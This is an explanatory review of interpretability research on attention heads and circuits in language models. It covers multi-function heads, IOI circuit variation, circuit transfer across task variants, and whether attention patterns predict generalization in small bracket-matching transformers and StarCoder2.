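The first head came from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how the model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. This head attends from one newline to an earlier one and helps compute the line width. On ordinary text, its attention patterns showed two more behaviours. The tokens for "1776" are "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three unrelated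 behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at.

Luger and colleagues checked whether the head handles the three cases differently by finding the directions along which its queries, keys and outputs vary most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs alike. They treat this as a hint, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A better test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and show that together they reproduce the original head.

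Attention patterns can fail to show the limits of a behaviour, even one that is easy to see. In the examples, the head appeared to join the two halves of any year from 1000 to 1999. QK attribution supported this, since it matched a feature for "1" with features for the three digits that follow. But when Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The rule fails for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those years, 1987 to 1999, appear often in modern text.

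The second head selects answers to multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had found that heads of this kind attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, as in the question about the end of World War II. On ordinary text, none of the passages where the head attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head did, and its queries, keys and outputs formed no clusters.

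QK attribution was more useful. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification function, and a two-speaker dialogue, the keys had features that marked some content as relevant, and the queries had features for being about to produce that content. The OV circuit copied whatever the attended position held. The head therefore seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text, including when it answers multiple-choice questions.

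Different features are active in each case, so it is hard to say whether the attention head has one behaviour or many similar ones. Luger and colleagues found that features for relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but that the head's key matrix maps them close together, which suggests a single general behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and could not describe the head precisely enough to test the description on new text.

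*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, also raises a doubt about the multiple-choice case itself. It compares prompts that give the question first with prompts that give the options first, in Llama 3 models. When the options come first, a left-to-right model can't mark one as correct while reading them, because it hasn't seen the question. A model that still answers correctly must be using another mechanism. The post covers only one family of models and the heads with the largest direct effects. Its author concedes that a circuit based on "correct answer" features could work through indirect effects or share its heads with the other mechanism.

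The third head was the hardest to understand from its patterns. The tokens that gave and received the most attention mostly named places, and some named people or teams, but individual examples were puzzling. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In another passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

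The Kidd example led Luger and colleagues to suspect that the head avoids things that belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities as being in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

The head's query and key matrices explain this result. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average similarity of 0.17. The head's query for a country has an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys for that country's cities and 0.01 with the keys for cities elsewhere. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, and the softmax gives the foreign city more of the weight.

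The same idea helped explain the attention to "a" in the passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at "a". The later head matched these with an Ivory Coast feature in its query. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. The median weight for 51 other African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but well below 0.87, so a mismatch with Zambia probably explains only part of the original weight.

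This mechanism didn't explain the rest of the head's behaviour. Some of its examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found one part of what the head does. They also studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B".

### Naming heads after tasks

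Names such as "name mover" or "answer selection head" come from the task on which researchers found the head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this practice for producing a catalogue of separate types that hides how heads are related and ignores heads that do several things.

Ablation doesn't solve the problem. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so the result shows that the head matters but not what it does. They add that heads in larger models seem to have more functions. Luger and colleagues note that a head can keep its functions separate by writing in different directions, which later components can read separately. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

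*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports both kinds of mismatch between attention and function. Changing the attention of some heads improved translation for several relations between words, across languages and grammatical problems. Other heads attended strongly to a relation, but changing their attention to it did not affect accuracy.

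Some attention heads seem to keep the same role across inputs. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined two Qwen3 models, one for coding and one for reasoning. In each model, a small set of heads in the later layers retrieved information from far back in the text, and these were the same heads for every input. This supports the general claim that certain heads retrieve information, but it doesn't show why a head retrieved one passage and not another, which an explanation of a particular answer needs to show.

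### One task, several circuits

Explanations based on circuits have the same problem. By Wang and colleagues' account, the IOI circuit detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried prompts where this should fail because both names are repeated. For example, they inserted "Mary was happy" into a prompt about John and Mary, just before the final words "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They also tried prompts in which the right name appears three times:

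| Times the right name appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model because the ablation hid the fact that "Mary", the correct answer, was also repeated. The test had removed the paths to the repetition-detecting heads from every token except the second "John", so those heads could detect only that "John" was repeated. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads split its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it focused on "John".

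Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on these prompts and found all the original components again, with extra connections from the added words. The list of components still applied, but the explanation of what they do was too simple.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for individual IOI prompts in three models, using 15 wordings, two orders of the names and 100 examples of each combination. In each model, they found a few clusters of similar circuits rather than a single IOI circuit. The circuits depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on the wording in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2 2B, the clusters were less distinct and did not clearly correspond to either order or wording.

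In GPT-2 small, a name mover in layer 9 shows what an attention map would miss. It attends from the last word to the right name in both orders, but for different reasons. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes a matching feature at the last word, and the name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the right name comes first, it can't be the second item, and the model relies on more general features for parallel structure. (These descriptions of the features come from a language model.)

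Whether prompts share a circuit also depends on how finely researchers describe the circuit. Franco and colleagues found only weak clusters when they compared which components or connections the circuits contained, but clear clusters when they also compared the signals that passed along the connections. This may explain why Nainani and colleagues found the same components throughout.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar contrast across six tasks and five models. It built a circuit for each example from the highest-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each circuit with one scoring method and 78.4% with another. For circuits of individual neurons, the figure was about 4%.

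However, the circuits of heads and MLPs may recur so reliably across prompts because they consist of parts the model uses for nearly everything, which would make them poor explanations of any one task. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, depending on the scoring method. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks.

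In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and measured its faithfulness on another version of the same task. Of the 136 pairs they compared across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, while all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence did.

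A circuit failed to transfer if it did worse on another version than that version's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise. Some of the failures may therefore be small, but others were large. In one task, the prompt listed which object was in which box and then asked about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

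A circuit's high score on a varied set of prompts doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them, either. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the questions about boxes and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone. But those separate circuits scored −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's tasks, and the combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from one or both of them. Adding more kinds of prompt to the search can therefore produce a circuit that works on every kind without revealing a single explanation for them.

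### Predicting which rule a model learned

Attention patterns may help predict how a model will treat new inputs, even if they don't explain its answers. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that read a string of brackets and answered true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the equal-count rule, the answer is true if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nested rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

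| Example | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where such strings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | Only in the test on new inputs |

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed on new ones. Models with one layer never learned the nested rule. Eighteen of them answered true on new strings whenever the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut would have failed on the familiar strings. Models with two or three layers varied widely.

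To predict which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones in the string up to and including it. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. They classified a head as hierarchical if its weights separated violations from all other brackets in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

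Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nested answer to more than half of the new strings. However, checking for such a head identified only 68% of the models that did so. The missed models fit Wen and colleagues' proof that a transformer can match brackets even with uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the patterns could predict the rule for models left out when they built the predictor. The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen other model, so guessing scores 0.50:

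| Predictor | Random models left out | All models with one training setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small. Someone who knows how a model was built and trained can predict better without looking at its attention, unless the training setting is new. General attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention near the end of the string, predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads do, so the prediction works without assuming that a head tracks nesting.

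Li and colleagues then studied 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the sentence's structure moves "does" to the front, while one that follows word order moves "doesn't". In 59 of the models, an early head attended to the main verb's "does" on familiar sentences, and 76% of these models followed the structure on new ones. The reported figures imply that 53 of all 79 models (67%) did so, which means that models with the head were only modestly more likely to follow the structure than models overall. The head's absence was more informative, since only about 8 of the 20 models without it followed the structure.

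### When making attention uniform strengthened the rule

If tracking violations is how the bracket models apply the nested rule, they should follow it less when their heads can't do so. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its weight evenly. The result depended on the type of hierarchical head:

- *Violation-detecting heads* always put more weight on violations. With uniform attention, models with these heads followed the nested rule less.
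- *Sign-matching heads* put more weight on violations only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise favour the other brackets. With uniform attention, models with these heads followed the nested rule more.

Both types were about equally good signs that a model follows the nested rule. Changing one head at a time gave the same results, but with weaker effects. A sign-matching pattern can therefore indicate that a model has learned the rule and still interfere with the model's use of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern is a side effect of learning the rule, or that it malfunctions on new strings.

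This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on new strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations. When they classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. The reversal shows that a correlation across models can be the opposite of a pattern's effect within a model, but it doesn't show that the heads used for prediction generally work against the rule.

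Testing ablation only on familiar strings would have been misleading. Making all attention uniform reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on new strings. The correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24, perhaps partly because ablation did so little damage on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. In the question-forming models, ablating the relevant heads left accuracy unchanged on familiar sentences and changed it by less than one percentage point on new ones.

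### Prediction as a standard of its own

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts what a model does with unseen inputs, even if the pattern it relies on doesn't cause the behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where studies can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing anyone's genes. They would also like AI models to have warnings similar to those in engineering, where a manufacturer specifies the conditions under which an instrument may fail.

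Their position is a form of instrumentalism, the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and need not describe reality. They also think causal tests have too many problems to be the only standard. Several explanations often fit the same ablation result, and findings from one set of inputs often don't hold for another.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the case for causal evidence. They distinguish three kinds of question, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

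| Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from these activations |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions |
| Would a different activation have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have worked on this prompt |

An activation may predict refusal without causing it, because some earlier step affects both. In the bracket models, depth and weight decay may be common causes, because they influence both the rule a model learns and the heads it develops. The drop from 0.85 to 0.73 on unfamiliar training settings would be expected if they account for part of the correlation. Such a correlation could weaken further when people change how they train models.

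Changing refusal on the tested prompts doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the result holds for new prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that interventions generalise automatically, and they recommend that researchers state which quantity an experiment measures, which interventions it covers and which other explanations remain possible. This should make it clearer when a finding will carry over to new inputs.

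Researchers can also use causal accounts to make predictions. Gurnee and colleagues used their account of line breaks to find "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's counting. Li and colleagues cite this result and a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others. In that study, features that caused a model's behaviour predicted its errors on new inputs better than features that didn't.

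The choice of standard depends on the claim. A sign-matching head is useful for forecasting which rule a bracket model will follow, whatever the head's effect. But saying that the model rejected a string because this head tracked the violations is a causal claim, and the ablations suggest that it could be backwards. Successful prediction therefore can't replace the third premise, that the output depends on what the head moved.

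### Prediction in larger models

In the bracket experiments, Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules, could write strings on which the rules gave different answers, and had hundreds of models in which to look for a correlation. Researchers rarely have these advantages with large language models. The bracket models had at most 153,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less in larger models. They describe the reversal they found as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

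Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried a related kind of prediction in StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, which filled in missing pieces of Java code. Katzy and colleagues grouped each head's attention patterns by shape, then trained a classifier for each task to predict from these groups whether the model's answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

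The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55–60% for variable names, text strings and true-or-false values to just over 70% for predicting whether the largest model had correctly ended a line. Attention patterns therefore contain some information about whether an answer is correct, but usually too little to rely on. The classifier was also trained on the same kinds of task it was tested on, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate it would be on unfamiliar inputs.

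Katzy and colleagues then set the outputs of selected heads to zero. In the 15-billion-parameter model, removing a few of the heads that mattered most to the classifier corrected up to 271 more of the 2,000 line endings than it spoiled. Removing heads associated with correct answers could also improve accuracy, so these heads were not simply helping the model get those answers right.

The improvement would probably be smaller in normal use. Half of the 2,000 answers were originally wrong, and a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. Removing too many of the selected heads made all the originally correct answers wrong and corrected none of the others. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, and that performance collapses when the last working circuit breaks, but they haven't tested this.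 They recommend using their method to choose which heads to study in more detail, since it finds patterns without explaining them.
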